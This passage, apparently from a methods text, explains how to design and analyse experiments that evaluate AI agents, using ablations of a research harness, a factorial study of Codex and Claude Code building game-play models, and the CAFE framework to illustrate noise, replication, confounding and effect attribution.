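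### Evaluating agents with designed experiments

Researchers who evaluate agents face the same design problems as the agents. Chen and colleagues tested their harness by removing parts of it, running one search per condition. Removing the shared forum, which includes the leaderboard, lowered the best score on sycophancy from 23.3% to 17.1%. Removing internet access but keeping a stored literature review raised it from 23.3% to 29.4%. These differences are almost the same size, so there is little reason to believe the first if the second is dismissed as noise. Chen and colleagues call the results suggestive and report that repeated searches under one condition differ by more than this.

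If the standard deviation between searches is about six points, detecting a six-point effect takes 16 searches per condition. Testing the forum, the internet and the review one at a time would need 64 searches. A factorial design that runs each of the eight combinations four times would measure all three main effects with the same precision using 32 searches.

In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a factorial experiment in which two agents, Codex and Claude Code, built models of how people play a cooperative word game. They crossed the two agents with two tasks, two measures of success, three levels of reasoning effort, three ways of splitting the data, and two amounts of training data, and ran each of the 144 combinations once.

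The main effects are replicated even though each combination is run only once. For a given agent, task and measure, there are 18 runs, with six at each level of effort. The difference between two levels therefore has a standard error of 0.58σ, compared with 1.41σ for a comparison of two single runs. But without repeated combinations, the researchers can't measure σ directly. They have to estimate it from the variation that the fitted effects don't explain, which includes both the agent's randomness and any interactions missing from the equation. For example, if extra effort helps on one split of the data but not on another, and the equation omits that interaction, the difference looks like noise.

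The design also limits some comparisons. Codex ran at low, medium and extra-high effort, and Claude Code at medium, high and maximum, so He and colleagues sensibly analyse effort only within each agent. The agents also differ in model and harness, so any comparison between them is confounded. Four runs failed a validity check, all with the same task and measure, so that part of the experiment is unbalanced. Repeating a few combinations for each agent and task would have measured the noise directly with few extra runs, but He and colleagues leave replication to future work.

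*CAFE* (2026) offers a framework for similar experiments on systems that combine several AI components, such as a search tool and a language model. It treats each choice of component or setting as a factor, and it allows for possible variation between runs in both the system and the model that judges its answers. The framework separately finds the configuration with the highest average score (selection) and estimates how much of the variation each factor and interaction explains (attribution). It also calculates the uncertainty of both results. However, the attributed shares still depend on which levels the researcher tries, as they did in Xiaoyi Li's analysis of the dashcam search.
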